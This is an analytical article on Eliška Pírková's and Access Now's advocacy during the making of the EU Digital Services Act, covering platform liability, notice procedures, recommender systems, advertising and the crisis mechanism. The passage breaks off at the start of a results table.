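# Eliška Pírková's advocacy on the EU Digital Services Act

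## The law before the DSA and what Pírková wanted from a new one

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on how online services deal with what their users post. It sets out when a service is legally responsible for illegal content, what it must do when someone reports a post, and which extra duties the largest platforms have. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, and the EU adopted it in October 2022. Eliška Pírková led Access Now's work on it. Access Now is an international digital rights organisation.

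Pírková is a human rights lawyer. According to her archived staff biography, Access Now's *Eliška Pírková*, she was a Senior Policy Analyst and the organisation's global lead on freedom of expression, and had earlier worked for international organisations and as a legal researcher. She also served as an independent expert on the Council of Europe's committee on combating hate speech. The texts she wrote or co-wrote show her own reasoning, while Access Now texts that quote her or list her as the contact, such as its proposed amendments to the DSA (Access Now, 2021), set out the organisation's position.

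### How an EU law comes about

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the law. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from all three then settle on one text in closed meetings known as trilogues, and Parliament and Council vote on the result. For the DSA, IEU Monitoring (2022) reported that lawyer-linguists had to check the text after the deal and before the votes, and that the law was to enter into force 20 days after publication. An advocate can try to influence the Commission before a draft exists, Parliament while it writes amendments, and the negotiators during the trilogues.

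A regulation like the DSA applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a goal that each state must meet through its own laws, so the rules can differ from country to country.

### The e-Commerce Directive

Before the DSA, the main EU law on the subject was the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Its Article 14 covers hosting services, which store what users post. As Barata summarises it, a host is exempt from liability while it has no "actual knowledge" of the illegal content and, where someone claims damages, no awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the content, it keeps the exemption only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove or block it. Lawyers call this conditional liability, although the liability itself comes from other laws, such as a country's defamation law. *Platform responsibility in the European Union* describes the directive as a framework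 of conditional exemptions.

The directive also forbids states from imposing general monitoring, which is a duty to check everything users post for illegal content. Under Recital 47, states may still order monitoring "in a specific case".

The directive lacks a procedure for removing content. It does not define a valid notice, specify how many days "expeditiously" allows, or give the person who posted the content a right to reply. Recital 40 encourages voluntary agreements on removal, and recital 46 lets each state add its own requirements, though few did. In *26 recommendations on content governance* (March 2020), Pírková and her Access Now colleague Javier Pallero blamed this patchwork for serious disparities in how countries applied the liability rules.

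Without this procedure, a cautious company has reason to remove a post even when the notice is doubtful. If it leaves the post up and a court later finds it illegal, the company loses its exemption and may have to pay, whereas removing a lawful post only annoys one user. If *p* is the chance that the post is illegal, *L* the cost of liability and *c* the cost of a wrongful removal, a company that considers only its own costs removes the post whenever *p* × *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *c*. With invented figures of €10,000 for *L* and €10 for *c*, it would remove any post with more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being illegal. Careful review would catch many of the mistakes, but it costs money, and a short deadline leaves no time for it.

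Pírková and Pallero described a second source of pressure on platforms. The directive did not clearly protect a platform that searched for illegal content on its own initiative, since whatever it found could count as actual knowledge. Yet politicians kept urging platforms to search, through instruments such as the EU's voluntary code of conduct on hate speech. A platform that did so had one more reason to remove content before assessing it carefully.

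### Germany, France and the one-hour deadline

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, required social networks to assess posts against German criminal law and remove the illegal ones. Pírková and Pallero objected to giving companies this job. They argued that an independent adjudicator has to weigh necessity and proportionality and gives a decision that the loser can appeal, whereas a company pursues other aims. They also complained that Facebook had made the legally required reporting form hard to find and much clumsier than its ordinary button for flagging posts. They did not regard the Federal Office of Justice, which fined Facebook in July 2019 for breaching the law's transparency rules, as politically independent, because it answers to the Minister of Justice.

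France followed with the Avia law, which its parliament passed in May 2020. According to the Library of Congress' *France* (2020), the law gave large platforms and search engines 24 hours to remove "clearly illegal" hateful content after a notice, and one hour to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse material that the authorities had reported. A company without adequate procedures risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. Pírková cited the law in December 2020, in a talk she gave at an online hacker congress with Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group. She said that time limits of one to 24 hours left users little chance to appeal, and that the threat of liability drove platforms to rely on content-recognition software.

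France's constitutional court had by then struck down both deadlines, in June 2020. According to the English translation of the ruling that Patrick Breyer hosts, the judges objected that one hour gave a service no time to obtain a court decision before removing the content, and that an appeal did not suspend the order. Disobeying the order carried a year in prison and a €250,000 fine. The Library of Congress reports that the judges found the 24-hour rule gave platforms too little time to judge legality, and that fines for each failure would encourage excessive removal.

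This strongly supported Pírková's case against short deadlines. It gave less support to her view that companies should not judge legality at all, because a complaint about too little time implies that a platform with more time might judge acceptably. France's national human rights commission, which had opposed the bill, came closer to that view when it objected to algorithms and barely trained moderators doing the work of judges.

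Her third example was an EU regulation on terrorist content that the Commission had proposed in 2018, with a one-hour limit for removal. Pírková and Pallero wrote that no research supported such a deadline, and that the author of a post would have no real chance to appeal in time. Parliament fixed many of the faults in April 2019, but in Access Now's *Terrorist Content Regulation*, a post of 7 October 2020, Pírková warned that the trilogue was moving away from Parliament's version. In March 2021 Access Now and 60 other organisations asked Parliament to reject the text, and their statement quoted her as saying that it put artistic freedom and journalistic content in jeopardy. The regulation became law that year and kept the one-hour limit.

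There is now some evidence on how it works. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, points to risks of over-removal and finds that moderation by authorities and platforms can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. These findings point in the direction she predicted. But the agency relied on research and expert interviews, which can identify a risk without measuring how many lawful posts are removed or how much of the problem the deadline causes.

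### The 26 recommendations

Pírková and Pallero addressed 13 of their recommendations to states, ten to companies and three to schemes that governments and companies run together. They wrote for lawmakers everywhere and said they drew on existing research for their proposed procedures. The 13 recommendations for states cover much of what the e-Commerce Directive had left unspecified.

Their central rule was that, in most cases, only an order from a court or an independent administrative body, and not a private person's complaint, should give a platform actual knowledge of illegal content. They argued that the platform would then face no liability for leaving a doubtful post online until an order arrived, which would remove the incentive to take it down.

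They allowed one exception, for "manifestly illegal" content, which anyone can recognise as illegal without further legal or factual analysis. Their standard example is material showing the sexual exploitation of children. A private notice about such content can create actual knowledge if the law clearly defines the type of content, most services could identify it, and the notice does not lead to a duty to search for more. Even then, they had in mind a temporary restriction, with an independent adjudicator reviewing the case without delay. They wanted the category narrow because the illegality of most illegal speech depends on who is speaking, to whom, and with what likely effect. Somebody at the platform still has to decide whether a post belongs in the category, so the exception leaves some room for private judgement, and the old incentive remains in borderline cases.

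From this follow four procedures for notice-and-action, the general name for any system in which someone reports content and the service must respond.

| Procedure | Content | What the service does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-notice | Copyright | Forwards the complaint to the user who posted the material, and does nothing more | The user, who removes it or replies within a set period |
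| Notice-wait-and-takedown | Alleged defamation and other speech that depends on context | Forwards the notice and waits a week before blocking or removing anything | The service, after the user has had a chance to object |
| Notice-and-judicial-takedown | Any content | Obeys the order | A court |
| Private notice-and-takedown | Manifestly illegal content only | Restricts access on receiving a private notice | The service at first, then an independent adjudicator |

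The defamation procedure has a gap, because Pírková and Pallero would make a service liable only when it disobeys an order or leaves manifestly illegal content online after a notice. A platform that ignored a defamation complaint would therefore face no liability, and the person defamed would have to go to court anyway.

Whatever the procedure, the platform should tell the user before it acts, and explain the reasons, the user's rights, the ways to appeal and the option of going to court. The user could then send a counter-notice, a reply to the complaint, before the platform did anything to the post. The law could make exceptions, for example where a warning would endanger the investigation of a serious crime. A valid notice would need a reason, the location of the content, evidence, some consideration of the defences open to the user and a declaration of good faith. The person complaining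 could stay anonymous. This protects victims who fear retaliation, but it is in some tension with another proposal, to penalise people who abuse the system.

They also wanted to limit automated tools because of the same concern with context. Software can match a known image but cannot tell a propaganda video from a news report that quotes it. They argued that states should never require filters, and that a match should not count as actual knowledge. Where platforms use such tools for takedowns, a human should be able to review the result. They went further than the directive by rejecting specific monitoring duties as well as general ones, because a filter looking for one forbidden video still has to scan every upload. For the same reason, they opposed "notice-and-stay-down", which obliges a platform to keep removed content from reappearing.

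As evidence of harm, the paper cites figures from Access Now's Digital Security Helpline, which assists activists, journalists and others at risk. About 311 of the helpline's cases in 2019, some 20% of the total, involved content moderation. These cases came from people who chose to ask for help, many of them after a platform had ignored or refused them, so the share doesn't measure how often platforms make wrong decisions. Some wanted wrongly removed content restored, and others wanted threats or impersonation taken down. The paper attributes the wrongful removals to errors in applying the platforms' own terms of service, which is a different cause from fear of legal liability. The cases do show that both kinds of mistake affect people who are especially vulnerable to the consequences, and that the platforms' own complaint channels often failed them.

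Digital rights groups shared many of these ideas. *Platform Regulation Done Right* (Berthélémy and Penfrat, 2020) set out the position of European Digital Rights, a network of such groups, in April 2020, with written submissions from Access Now and seven other organisations. The legal scholar van de Kerkhof argues that the exemption should be narrowed, not made harder to lose, because hosting services have become key infrastructure for public debate and now run sophisticated moderation systems.

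### Can courts do the job?

The main weakness of the model is that platforms handle more complaints than courts could hear as ordinary lawsuits. A post can also do harm long before a judge considers it. Pírková and Pallero partly conceded this, writing that the safeguards of a proper adjudicator are "sometimes difficult to apply in practice" because some cases need a swift response and governments are short of resources. They still concluded that states should strengthen access to justice.

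Pírková returned to the problem in her prepared remarks at a December 2020 talk with Schmon, days after the Commission published a draft that left the first assessment of legality with platforms. She said that judicial review would put a big burden on national courts, and that many governments considered it very expensive and did not always want to set up special courts or "e-courts". Access Now had still wanted more public scrutiny, because the draft confirmed a situation in which platforms "call the final shots".

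This acknowledges the burden and restates the goal. Neither the talk nor the paper's chapter on state regulation estimates how many cases to expect or how long each would take, which a justice minister would want to know.

The model contains a better reply than the one she gave. Notice-and-notice would settle some copyright disputes without a judge. An independent administrative body could also issue orders, presumably faster and at lower cost than a court. In urgent cases, the paper would allow temporary blocking while a decision is pending, if the law specifies the type of content. The idea of e-courts dated back to at least 2000, when recital 52 of the directive, on EUR-Lex, asked states to examine electronic access to judicial procedures because online damage is rapid and spreads widely. The hard case is a campaign of abuse whose illegality depends on context, because the victim has to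 wait for a decision unless the law provides for temporary blocking of that kind of content.

### The texts of October and November 2020

While the Commission was still drafting the DSA, Access Now turned its global recommendations into proposals for the EU. Pírková presented them in *How the Digital Services Act could hack Big Tech’s human rights problem*, an Access Now post of 15 October 2020 that introduced three position papers. The first paper carried over the global recommendations' response mechanisms for illegal content and safeguards for users.

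The second covered legal content that may do harm, such as much disinformation. Access Now warned lawmakers against making companies censor such content. The organization proposed graded transparency duties for recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what a user sees, so that regulation would address how posts spread while leaving lawful speech online.

The third paper dealt with enforcement and cited lessons from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It called for a network of independent national regulators, a coordinating body at EU level and a new European regulator with enough money and power to make platforms comply. That regulator would check whether platforms followed the procedural safeguards, which is consistent with letting courts decide whether individual posts are legal.

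A month later Pirkova (2020), in *The fundamental rights concerns at the heart of new EU online content*, accused the Commission of undermining its own reform and wrote that the EU should "stop preaching water and drinking wine". The Commission promised one harmonised framework but was also pushing separate laws for particular kinds of content, namely the terrorist content regulation and an interim regulation that let platforms continue voluntary detection of child sexual abuse material. National governments were also passing their own platform laws, which she thought hard to reconcile with their treaty duty not to jeopardise the EU's aims.

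Pírková also objected to the legal basis of the two EU proposals. The Commission had relied on Article 114, which covers the single market, although the proposals aimed to fight crime, which falls under police and judicial cooperation. In her view, this put private companies in charge of work that belongs to public authorities. The argument is awkward for a supporter of the DSA, which also rests on Article 114. Her best answer is that the DSA regulates services in general, while the two proposals target particular crimes.

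The op-ed also treats two different proposals as one. Her objection to a "broad obligation" to take proactive measures fits the terrorist content regulation but not the interim regulation as well. The interim regulation permitted detection without requiring it, and eight months earlier she and Pallero had named child sexual abuse material as the typical case in which automated tools were acceptable.

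## Her response to the Commission's proposal, 2020 to 2021

The Commission published its draft on 15 December 2020, and Access Now responded the same day. In Access Now's statement, Pírková called the draft's emphasis on human rights "a victory in a decisive battle" but added that the war was not yet won. About two weeks later, she and Schmon discussed the text in more detail in a talk at rC3, an online hacker congress. They summed up the draft on a slide as a good intention with imperfect solutions, and Pírková told the audience that the Commission had really listened this time.

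She welcomed the existing rules that the European Commission's *Single Market For Digital Services (Digital Services Act) and amending Directive 2000/31/EC* (2020) kept, including conditional liability in Article 5 and the ban on general monitoring in Article 7. She also welcomed a new legal duty to report yearly on content moderation, which Access Now said had been a voluntary commitment until then. Very large online platforms (VLOPs), those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, got extra duties, which Access Now saw as recognition of the harm done by business models that depend on harvesting data.

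Pírková also stood by Access Now's earlier warning against restricting lawful but "potentially harmful" content, because she believed vague categories always lead to human rights abuse. The draft's notice procedure covered only illegal content, but she noted that other provisions dealt with posts that broke only a platform's own terms, and said it was unclear how those provisions would work in practice.

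### The "Good Samaritan" clause

She also welcomed Article 6, which protects platforms that voluntarily search for illegal content. People called it the Good Samaritan clause, after a principle in Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act that lets platforms remove content without becoming liable for it. Pírková thought the name unfortunate because it comes from American law.

The clause addresses the risk, which she and Pallero had described in March 2020, that a platform could gain actual knowledge of illegal content through its own searches. For example, a platform might follow the Commission's 2018 advice to look for illegal content and scan its uploads for terrorist videos. If the software flags a clip and a moderator watches it, the platform may then have actual knowledge, so it can be liable if it leaves the clip up and a court later finds it illegal. It would not have faced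 that liability if it had never searched. Pírková said the threat of liability often led platforms to remove content very quickly.

Under Article 6, a platform would not lose its exemption from liability "solely because" it carried out voluntary investigations. Pírková expected this legal certainty to reduce the removal of lawful speech. When someone in the audience asked how the clause would work, she said platforms could search "without the fear of being held liable". She did not expect the clause to create blanket immunity, because conditional liability and the ban on general monitoring would still apply.

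Her answer overstates what the clause does. A host can lose its exemption altogether if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, what users post, and a platform that searches its own service might look active. Article 6 removes that danger. But the platform can still gain actual knowledge of a particular clip, since recital 22 of the same draft lists a provider's own investigations among the ways it can do so. A moderator who has watched the clip therefore has the same reason as before to delete it when in doubt. If the clause also led platforms to search more, they would find more doubtful posts, and wrongful removals could increase.

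During the talk, Schmon also said it was unclear how platforms would use voluntary measures under the draft. Its new systems for notices, complaints and disputes could all make a platform aware of illegal content and so expose it to liability. EFF's *Digital Services Act Proposal* (2021), which lists Schmon as its contact, makes the point more fully. It welcomes Article 6 but warns that voluntary searches can trigger liability, and that the draft requires platforms to search diligently without explaining what diligence means. Given recital 22, EFF's reading is more accurate.

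### Who decides, and when the user hears about it

Pírková was especially disappointed that platforms would still judge whether content is legal. Under Article 14, a notice from anyone counted as giving a host actual knowledge if it included reasons, the exact location of the content, the sender's name and email address, and a declaration of good faith. She and Pallero had wanted actual knowledge to come from a court or an independent body in most cases.

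EFF wanted Parliament to delete this rule and called the knowledge it created a fiction. A host that reads a defamation complaint learns that somebody objects to a post, not that the post is false and unlawful. Recital 22 softened the rule a little by requiring a notice precise enough for a diligent company to identify the illegality. On that reading, a complaint about a post of truly doubtful legality would create no knowledge. But Article 14(3) did not repeat the condition, and a cautious company would probably remove the post anyway.

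She also objected that the draft had one procedure for every kind of illegal content, whereas she and Pallero had proposed four. She was again concerned about context, which she said could include a country's history and politics. The draft made some small distinctions. For instance, people who reported child sexual abuse material could stay anonymous, and EU copyright law continued to apply alongside the new rules. But an advertisement for counterfeit handbags and an alleged libel would go through the same steps. Separate procedures have drawbacks too, because someone must first decide which category a complaint belongs to, and people who want a post removed would have reason to choose the category that gets the fastest result.

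She also objected that users would hear too late about a complaint against their posts. Article 15 required a host to inform the user and give reasons at the latest when it removed the post. The user then had at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform could not use software alone to decide the complaint. Pírková still wanted platforms to warn users beforehand and let them submit a counter-notice. The timing matters because some posts lose their value quickly, such as the announcement of a Saturday demonstration that a platform deletes and restores only on Monday.

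However, adding a waiting period to the draft would not have been enough. A complete notice already gave a host actual knowledge, so a platform that waited a week for the user's reply would have risked losing its liability exemption. To give users a real chance to answer, Parliament would also have had to change the legal effect of a notice or protect hosts from liability while they waited.

### Transparency and advertising

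Pírková said that transparency was a precondition for finding solutions, but would never be enough to hold platforms accountable. Platforms had told the authorities so little about their moderation that lawmakers had no evidence to work with. The reports platforms published focused on how much content they removed and how fast, and neither figure shows whether the removals were correct.

Many of the figures Article 13 required were of the same kind, such as the number of notices and the average time platforms took to act on them. But it also required the number of decisions that platforms reversed after complaints, and Article 23 required indicators of how accurate automated tools were. These come closer to measuring quality, although the number of reversals leaves out wrong decisions that users never complained about.

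Pírková wanted more than transparency because she saw the problem mainly in how platforms distribute content, and less in how they moderate it. In her account, their business depends on attention, and they often amplify sensational posts because these keep people on the site longer. A report can document this practice, but the platform may continue unless users can refuse it or a regulator can forbid it.

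Pírková and Access Now wanted the EU to ban advertising that targets people by tracking their behaviour, including across different companies' services. Article 24 of the draft only required platforms to label each advertisement, name the advertiser and explain the main criteria for showing it to a particular user, while Article 30 required VLOPs to keep a public archive of advertisements. Pírková pointed out that a report by Parliament's legal affairs committee had already called for targeted advertising to be phased out and eventually banned. She thought the draft omitted this because of a lack of will or pressure from lobbyists.

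The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises the EU institutions on privacy, soon took a similar view. In a February 2021 opinion on the draft, the Supervisor urged lawmakers to consider phasing out and eventually banning targeted advertising "on the basis of pervasive tracking" (EDPS, 2021).

The case for banning tracking-based advertising is stronger on privacy than on sensational content. Without tracking, platforms would have less reason to collect data about what people do, but they would still earn more when people stay longer, because advertisers who choose pages by subject also pay for attention. Pírková admitted that the wording needed care and that some effects could "play out badly in practice". Access Now was still working out its position, and she didn't estimate what a ban would cost small advertisers or the sites that depend on them.

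### Did the draft leave out control over recommender systems?

Pírková made a similar complaint about recommender systems. She said the draft provided for transparency and explanation but did very little to return control to users, and that the possibility of opting out was "very much left outside of the scope". Schmon was more positive in the same talk, saying the Commission had made a start by giving users a better way to decide on recommended content.

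The disagreement comes from one badly worded sentence in Article 29. It required very large online platforms to describe in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them "that they may have made available, including at least one option which is not ...". Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests.

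Article 29 can be read in two ways when a video site ranks everything by what each user has watched and offers no alternative. On a narrow reading, the site only has to describe the options it offers, so it has none to describe. On a broader reading, the last phrase requires the site to build an alternative, such as a list of videos in date order. The words "may have made available" favour the narrow reading, but "at least one" makes little sense if the number can be zero.

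The broader reading of Article 29 had more support. Recital 62 said that VLOPs should ensure that users have alternatives, including ones without profiling. EDPS and EFF both understood Article 29 as giving users such a choice, as did ARTICLE 19 in *Regulation of recommender systems in the EU* (2021). But the technology-industry blog Project DisCo described the original draft as a duty to disclose parameters and acknowledge any options, and treated a compulsory option without profiling as something that members of Parliament wanted to add. Bertuzzi's report for Euractiv, reposted as *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021), also presents that option as a revision. The adopted law ended the uncertainty. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that very large platforms must now offer at least one recommender system without profiling.

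Pírková's remark was too sweeping a description of the December draft. She was right that profiling could remain the default and that users would have little say in how a system ranked things for them. But she left out a phrase that most of these readers took as a right to refuse profiling, and even on the narrow reading, the text covered the subject.

### The amendments of May 2021

In May 2021 Access Now published its proposed amendments alongside the Commission's wording, with Pírková listed as the contact. It gave hardly any reasons for individual changes, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from her earlier comments and from organisations that asked for similar things. The document contains no new wording for Article 14, on notices, or Article 24, on advertising, although both were among her main complaints. Access Now had dealt with both subjects in separate papers, but the document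 contained no ready-made text on counter-notices for members of Parliament to use.

Article 19 gave priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with proven expertise that represented "collective interests" and were independent of platforms. Under recital 46, these could include police units and groups of copyright holders. Access Now's wording replaced "collective" with "public" interests and also required independence from the member state's public authorities. EFF explained such limits by noting that users need protection from government intrusion and that rights holders have a financial interest in removals. Police could still have sent ordinary notices or used formal orders. The new wording might also have excluded semi-public bodies, perhaps including some hotlines for child sexual abuse material, while leaving room for Europol, which is an EU agency rather than a member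 state authority.

Access Now also wanted platforms to work directly with grassroots trusted flaggers during national emergencies. Local groups may understand a crisis better than a distant moderation team. But the amendment did not define an emergency or fund the groups, which would have had to handle the extra work when they were already under strain.

In December Access Now had complained that the yearly risk assessment relied mainly on platforms assessing themselves. This was partly unfair, because the draft also required independent audits that covered the assessment. The organisation now proposed that platforms carry out a human rights impact assessment before harm occurred. It would cover every right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, whereas the draft had named four areas. Platforms would publish a summary, and non-governmental organisations could challenge the result if they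 had enough evidence of serious risks.

The duty would apply to any online platform that used algorithmic systems for moderation, recommendations and advertising. Smaller services can harm their users too, but the costs would have been considerable. Platforms constantly adjust their ranking software, and Access Now did not specify which changes would require a new assessment. EFF, by contrast, supported lighter duties for smaller companies. At rC3, Schmon had worried that the draft's duties might burden alternative platforms such as Mastodon, and Pírková had agreed with him. There was also a drafting problem, because Article 25 restricted this whole part of the law to VLOPs and Access Now proposed no change to that article.

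In a smaller change, Access Now replaced the Commission's phrase "any negative effects" on rights with "disproportionate and unjustified interference". The new wording follows human rights law, which permits some restrictions on rights. But it also makes the platform judge, at least initially, what is proportionate. This is in tension with Pírková's earlier work, in which she and Pallero argued that companies should not make that judgment for individual posts.

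Article 28 required very large online platforms to pay for a yearly audit by an independent organisation with technical expertise. Access Now wanted the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency to do the audits with a non-profit organisation. That would have addressed its complaint about limited public oversight and avoided auditors who depend on platforms for future business. But the agency mainly does research and gives advice. To audit platforms, it would have had to test complex software and check duties far from its field, such as whether online marketplaces verify the identity of traders. The amendment gave it no extra staff. Access Now also did not include a rule to stop an NGO from auditing a platform while challenging that platform's impact assessment.

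**Recommender systems.** Access Now wanted recommender systems on VLOPs to be off unless users opted in. Users who opted in would be able to exclude topics or sources, have their profiles deleted and opt out at any time, and those who refused could still use the service. Access Now based the opt-in requirement on the principle in EU privacy law that services should protect personal data by default. It also asked for the transparency rules to cover smaller platforms, and for details of the models, the data they use and how companies had tested them. ARTICLE 19's *Digital Services Act* (2021) also asked for the rules to cover all platforms, and proposed a separate article in another part of the law, which would have avoided the problem with Article 25.

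The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had recommended much of this three months earlier, including an opt-in and the right to view and delete profiles. Access Now also proposed an amendment allowing profiling for content moderation only where strictly necessary, and its wording was almost exactly the supervisor's. Access Now therefore probably borrowed some of its proposals from this public authority.

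The supervisor's version of the opt-in was easier to apply because it switched off only recommendations that use profiling. Access Now's wording covered all recommender systems, which the draft defined broadly enough to include search results and any automated ordering of posts. Taken literally, this wording would have denied users who had not opted in a feed sorted by date. Access Now also listed logs of recommended content among the information to include in a platform's terms and conditions, which are the same for every user. The argument over defaults continued after the negotiations. In its September 2025 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, asks platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards profiling (EDPB (2025)), which is weaker than requiring an opt-in.

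Article 31 of the proposal let vetted researchers obtain data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks, but only if they belonged to academic institutions. Access Now wanted to extend this access to NGOs that defend consumers or fundamental rights, a change from which it stood to benefit itself. The change fits its other proposals, since an NGO can hardly audit a platform or challenge its assessment without data.

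The conditions for NGOs were looser than those for academics. Academics had to be independent of commercial interests, have relevant expertise and be able to keep the data secure. For NGOs, Access Now asked only for proper legal status, public-interest aims and activity in the field. An NGO funded by a platform's competitor, or one unable to protect sensitive records, could have qualified. Applying the academic conditions to NGOs would have excluded both, though small NGOs might then have struggled to qualify.

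## The negotiations and what the adopted law kept, 2021 to 2022

While Parliament and the Council were working on the DSA, several governments were drafting platform laws of their own. In an April 2021 post, *Regulating online platforms*, Pírková's organisation, Access Now, called these laws the biggest obstacle to the DSA. France wanted new moderation duties for platforms and hoped to extend the DSA itself to "potentially harmful" content. Poland planned a Freedom of Speech Council, whose five members would meet in private and could order a platform to restore a post within 24 hours. Access Now feared 27 different enforcement systems and asked governments to concentrate on the EU negotiations.

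It mostly got what it wanted on this point. Under recital 9 of the adopted law, member states should not keep or add national requirements on matters the DSA covers, unless the DSA allows them. But uniform rules can displace stricter national protections. HateAid, a German organisation that advises victims of online abuse, warned in *Quality over Speed* (2022) that the DSA would override German rules protecting minors on platforms with a million or more users.

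### The Alliance and the fight in Parliament

EFF and Access Now founded the DSA Human Rights Alliance in 2021, according to the civil liberties group Liberties. Its members wanted the EU to consider how the law would affect people outside Europe. In the Alliance's October 2021 press release, Pírková warned that a bad DSA could set off "a wave of dangerous copycat legislation". The Alliance described Germany's NetzDG as a model for laws in Ethiopia, Nigeria, India and Singapore. Those laws are weaker evidence for the warning than they seem, because a government that already wants to censor may cite a German law only as a pretext.

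Parliament's committees posed the more immediate threat. Access Now followed its general amendments of May 2021 with separate ones for the internal market committee (IMCO), which led Parliament's work on the DSA, and the legal affairs committee (JURI). In September it joined EFF, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and 11 other organisations in a letter opposing several ideas in the two committees' draft reports.

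JURI's draft would have removed the liability exemption from any service that "optimise[s], classif[ies], organise[s] or otherwise promote[s]" content, which describes almost every platform with a feed. It would also have removed the exemption from platforms that breached their new due diligence duties. A company that published an incomplete transparency report could then have become liable for a user's libel, although the two are unrelated. The drafts also contained removal deadlines as short as 30 minutes or 24 hours. The signatories asked Parliament to reject all of this and to keep private messaging out of the DSA. In a release about the letter, Access Now quoted Pírková saying that a wrong turn could "steamroll freedom of expression".

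Twelve members of the DSA Human Rights Alliance signed *The European Union Should Set a High Bar To Protect Fundamental Rights* in October 2021. The paper repeated the objections to automatic knowledge and to police forces as trusted flaggers, and described how Facebook handled complaints under NetzDG. Facebook first checked each reported post against its own rules and removed violations worldwide, so it never assessed the removed posts under German law or counted them in the report the law required. This example also raises a problem for Pírková's 2020 model, because even if only a court can establish illegality, a platform can still remove a post under its own terms.

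Six days later Access Now published an overview of the negotiations and the human rights safeguards they still needed. IMCO voted in December, and Access Now welcomed the result because the committee had kept conditional liability, avoided short deadlines and added rules on manipulative design. Pírková said the committee "did not cave in to corporate interest". Her description is incomplete, because platforms also had good reason to oppose wider liability and 30-minute deadlines. Access Now still wanted tighter advertising rules, better protection of anonymity and a judge's approval before police could obtain users' data. It also opposed a "media exemption", which would have given publishers' content privileged treatment.

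Parliament adopted its position in January 2022 without the media exemption. Access Now's *What's next for the EU's DSA?*, published in February, praised the position's ban on legally required upload filters and its safeguards against excessive removal. For the trilogue, Access Now asked for independent judicial oversight of access to user data, more independent trusted flaggers and more practical risk assessments. It also worried that France, which chaired the Council, wanted to finish the negotiations within six months.

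By April the DSA Human Rights Alliance had 27 members, ten of which signed its *Don't compromise on the protection of fundamental rights in the ongoing negotiations*. They asked negotiators to keep Parliament's Article 7(1a), which barred laws from forcing platforms to use automated decision-making, and its protection of private communication. They also wanted platforms to report their number of moderators for each official language. A new recital pointed large platforms to a voluntary code under which companies process hate speech notices within 24 hours. The Alliance objected that the Commission judged the code's success mainly by the speed and number of removals, with little attention to their accuracy.

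### The April deal and the July guide

The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 22 to 23 April 2022. In Access Now's *EU's political deal on the Digital Services Act*, Pírková said they had agreed on a DSA that "puts people first" but could have been more ambitious. Access Now was glad that they had dropped one proposal to make search engines de-list illegal content and whole websites, and another to make people who upload pornography register a mobile phone number.

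It counted two additions as gains. Platforms could no longer use sensitive data, such as religion or sexual orientation, to target advertisements. A second rule prohibited "dark patterns", interface designs that manipulate users, although negotiators had greatly shortened Parliament's list of forbidden practices. The main losses were the safeguards for encryption and the ban on legally requiring platforms to make automated decisions. The second loss matters because Article 8 of the adopted law forbids only general monitoring. A court can still order a platform to find copies of a particular post, which usually requires software on a large service.

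Parliament approved the final text on 5 July. *The Digital Services Act*, a guide Access Now published that month, called the advertising ban "only a partial victory" because intrusive targeting can work without sensitive data. EDRi added that the ban covers online platforms but not the advertising networks on ordinary websites. The guide also acknowledged that the dark-patterns rule added little to existing consumer and data protection law. Pírková sounded more enthusiastic in an EDRi statement carried by EUbusiness, calling the two measures "important turning points".

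The guide is unreliable on two details. It says users will get a recommender option without profiling but omits that Article 38 requires this only of very large platforms and search engines. It also gives 1 January 2024 as the latest date for the DSA to start applying generally, whereas European Sources Online gives 17 February 2024. The Council endorsed the law on 4 October 2022, and the EU published it on 27 October.

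### The crisis response mechanism

On 22 March 2022, about four weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Commission proposed to member states a crisis mechanism that neither Parliament nor the Council had included in its negotiating position (Bertuzzi, 2022, *DSA*). Access Now called this late addition "incredibly alarming". Under the proposal, the Commission alone could decide that a crisis existed and require large platforms to respond, with no time limit.

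Pírková accepted that platforms should act in emergencies, but she argued in Access Now's *Civil society to EU* that "human rights abuses peak both offline and online" during a declared emergency, so the power needed checks. Access Now asked for a clear definition of a crisis, a time limit and public information about the Commission's talks with platforms. The joint statement Access Now was promoting, EDRi's *New Crisis Response Mechanism and Other Last Minute Additions to the DSA* (2022), also called for review by Parliament and regular assessment by an independent court.

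Under the final version, Article 36, the Commission needs a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services before it can act. Each member state's Digital Services Coordinator has a vote on the Board. The Commission chairs the Board but cannot vote, according to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022). With the Board's recommendation, the Commission may require very large platforms or search engines to assess whether they contribute significantly to a serious threat, limit that contribution and report back. The company chooses the measures, and the Commission monitors them and can order the company to review them. The measures may last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more if the Board recommends it.

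For example, a video platform might respond to a war by showing unverified battlefield footage to fewer people. This would slow the spread of propaganda, but it could also make evidence of war crimes harder to find. The choice would formally be the platform's own, but a company that the Commission supervises may not feel free to refuse a suggestion.

The Board's role and the time limit answer two of the main objections. The definition of a crisis remains broad, since it covers "extraordinary circumstances" that lead to a serious threat to public security or health. The DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* points out that the law's examples even include emerging conflicts. The Commission must publish its decision, but Article 36 does not require it to publish its dialogue with a platform. The Commission doesn't need a judge's approval and only has to report to Parliament and the Council.

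### Results by article

The table compares the main demands of Pírková and Access Now with the law published in the Official Journal. "Won" means the law contains what they asked for, whether or not their advocacy was the reason.

| Demand | Adopted law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Liability** | | |
| Keep conditional liability and the ban on general monitoring | Articles 6 and 8 keep both | Won |
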